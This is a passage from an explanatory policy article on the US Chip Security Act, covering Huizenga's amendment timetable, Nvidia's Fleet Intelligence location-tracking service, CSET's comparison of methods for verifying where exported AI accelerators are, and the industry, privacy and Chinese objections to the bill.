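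Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a holder could prepare for them. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case illustrate that risk. But the word "periodic" doesn't prevent Commerce from ordering surprise visits in its regulations.

In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets this timetable:

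| Time after the law takes effect | What the Commerce Department does |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publishes proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issues a final rule and starts requiring a mechanism |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more years | Assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms |

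The first stronger mechanisms could therefore arrive four years after the law, which is most of an accelerator's working life. The July 2025 draft obliged Commerce to require any mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas Huizenga's version lets Commerce decide whether to require them.

The amendment could also change when companies must report a chip that stops responding. In the July 2025 draft, exporters had to tell Commerce if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. A lack of response would rarely meet that test on its own. Huizenga's version lets Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. If Commerce includes this requirement in its final rule, a chip that stops responding to its landmark could trigger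 a report without any other evidence.

The act would also let the department set different requirements for different regions and companies, and accept certifications from any operator it considers reliable. The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which would supply the site inventories that Avellar and Grunewald found missing. It could waive the whole scheme if it found, among other things, that the requirements unduly burden US competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

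### Reporting a location without enforcing a rule

Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely. Geofencing would make the chip work only inside a set area, which is the self-enforced location rule discussed in earlier sections. The July 2025 draft contains the same words.

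If the Singapore server were subject to this law and its holder shipped it to Shenzhen, its eight accelerators would run there as before. A landmark might get slow replies or none, the exporter would report this, and Commerce would begin making inquiries in Singapore. Whoever sold or moved the server would face the penalties. The chips would need no firmware rules for missing evidence, so an honest owner whose network link broke would have some paperwork to do but could keep using its machines.

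An early version of the bill told Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips, but Huizenga's amendment leaves this out. The clause about kill switches limits what the law directs Commerce to do but does not ban them, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers.

Huizenga's version also does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so makers can choose whether to add satellite receivers, motion sensors and sealed cases. The mandate can still cover pings because new firmware can use the device key already in the chip. The July 2025 wording was less clear because it excluded "hardware-based" location verification, which could arguably include a signature from a key fused into the chip.

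A scheme that only reports is useful only if someone follows up on the reports. Transformer describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that enforces export controls, as extremely short of resources. A million exported accelerators would fill about 125,000 servers. If 1% of those servers failed a check for innocent reasons, BIS would have 1,250 false leads to investigate in addition to any real smuggling cases.

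### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Chip Security Act's route to becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website, reports that in July 2026 senators planned to add the act to their version of the NDAA, together with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment.

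Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of 4 December, the defence bill's final text had not been published but was expected within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which does not make clear how much Commerce would rely on pings. The bills' inclusion in the defence bill is not guaranteed until Congress votes. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

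### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia began offering a location service to data centre customers in December 2025. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported Nvidia's assurance that the service had no kill switch. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 at no charge, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Fleet Intelligence also monitors the health of a customer's chips and checks their integrity.

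The customer installs a program on its servers. Parameter's *Can new tracking software end the 160 million smuggling crisis* explains that the service turns network data and system information into coordinates and shows the customer IP addresses and map markers on a dashboard. Communication delay is better evidence of location than an IP address, which is weak evidence because a chip's holder can relay traffic. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses both delay and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be. The delay locates the chip only if the chip itself signs the reply.

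Fleet Intelligence started as a voluntary service, which smugglers had no reason to use, but Nvidia has since made it mandatory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

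*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites in person. The announcement also changes the likely audience for the results, which was at first mainly the customer. Nvidia now describes the tool as a way to verify products' location and identity for export compliance, and Faisal writes that it can support US government audits.

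International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia reseller, has its Asian hub in Malaysia. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the wider set of new export rules was "another hurdle" for honest customers there. He said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for chips.

Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article also cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait, but precise enough to show that a chip in either city is not in China.

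Coverage is a bigger limit than accuracy. The 100,000 monitored chips are less than a quarter of the 450,000 that smugglers may have moved in two years, and they belong to customers who agreed to the monitoring. The new requirement would expose a neocloud that bought 2,000 accelerators and could show Nvidia only 500, but not a shell company that bought servers through a reseller and never called itself a cloud provider.

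### What Nvidia told Representative Foster

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could do what the bill requires. When technical safeguards came up, Foster said, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the MIT Technology Review report.

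This account of a private conversation comes only from Foster, who wants the bill to pass. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. The account became easier to believe eighteen days after MIT Technology Review published the interview, when Nvidia announced that it would require customers abroad to install location software. However, providing software for cooperative customers to install is easier than building a location check that can withstand a dishonest customer.

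### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026, Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, a comparison of ways to check where exported chips are. Tavenner's interview sets out their method. They judged each option on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and looked at five categories:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends a chip to be examined
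- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which covers satellite positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and pings

CSET found that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Avellar and Grunewald are less strict. They recommend sending randomly chosen chips to US embassies and see a use for video tours. Their view differs from CSET's partly because the purposes differ. A mail-in request can deter smugglers even if a determined one could cheat it, but CSET was asking which methods should satisfy a legal requirement on their own. It recommends that BIS accept any method that meets all four criteria.

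Inventory tools fail CSET's test on security, but some versions of the bill would let a trusted operator certify its own stock. This approach in effect depends on those operators being honest.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each one what inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips each method would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Once a landmark is running, it can query thousands of chips a day for almost nothing, while every inspection needs someone to travel. Because all the scenarios come from one model, they test whether the result depends on particular prices or smuggling rates, but even 10 million of them can't reveal a mistake in how the model represents smugglers, such as how often they would manage to extract a key.

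Feldgoise himself says that pings have serious limitations and that inspectors would still have to follow up. He expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

### The case against the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Infeasible" has become hard to defend, because developers have built prototypes on the H100, Nvidia already monitors more than 100,000 chips, and the bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, including ordinary audits. "Untested" is fairer, because the error rate at large scale is still unknown, and Commerce would have only a year to write rules that depend on it.

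Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, and no location check can solve the problem, because the chip is in Singapore either way. The remedy has to be a rule about who uses the chips. Commerce issued rules on remote access in November 2026, and the AI Overwatch Act would also restrict Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centres.

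Recent accelerators have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects a customer's data and produces attestations. CSET favours adding the ping function there through a firmware update. Signing in ordinary software would be cheaper but less secure, and signing in new hardware would leave out chips already sold. In the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton argues that giving this area a path to the network would defeat its purpose. He also thinks attackers could flood the landmarks with traffic or tamper with network delays.

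He is right that new firmware on every exported chip could contain a flaw that affects all of them, but that wouldn't necessarily make the protection worthless. The chips already sign attestations for remote verifiers, with the server's CPU relaying the messages, and a routine that signs a random number doesn't need access to customer data. Attacks on the landmarks would also do limited harm under this bill. They could make chips that are where they should be look distant or unresponsive, which would waste investigators' time, but no chip would stop working. Such attacks would be a much more serious objection to a rule that the chips enforced on themselves.

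Dalton also warns that smugglers could keep chips in places where the timing is ambiguous, such as near a border. Commerce could require inspections in those areas, since Huizenga's amendment allows different methods in different regions.

Supporters' replies to privacy concerns are only partly convincing. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that timing checks can confirm a location without sending any additional data. This is nearly true. A signed reply reveals which chip answered and roughly how far away it is, but not what the chip is computing. The CAIS Action Fund rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let the US government read messages, because a location check decrypts nothing. It also says the location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. But under Huizenga's amendment,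 Commerce could keep its own record of every chip's location and user and require companies to supply the information.

Foreign customers may prefer chips that don't report to an American company. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve American leadership in AI. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology. The bill's supporters offer customers easier access to chips in exchange. The July 2025 draft suggests that trackable chips could bring more countries "streamlined and larger shipments", and Huizenga's amendment has Commerce recommend looser export rules for them. Rudometkin's answer to Martin suggests that some buyers would accept tracking on those terms. But Commerce would only be recommending the looser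 rules, and the tracking would be compulsory whether or not they were adopted.

China has the most obvious reason to object. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its reaction to the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill. In July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

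The bill's kill-switch clause is a partial answer, and so is Nvidia's release of Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project, which lets customers inspect the program that runs on their servers. Neither lets a buyer inspect the firmware inside the accelerator. The chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, which prevents a smuggler from removing a location check but also prevents a customer from replacing code it doesn't trust. The clause limits only what the law directs the Commerce Department to demand, not what Nvidia could add on its own.
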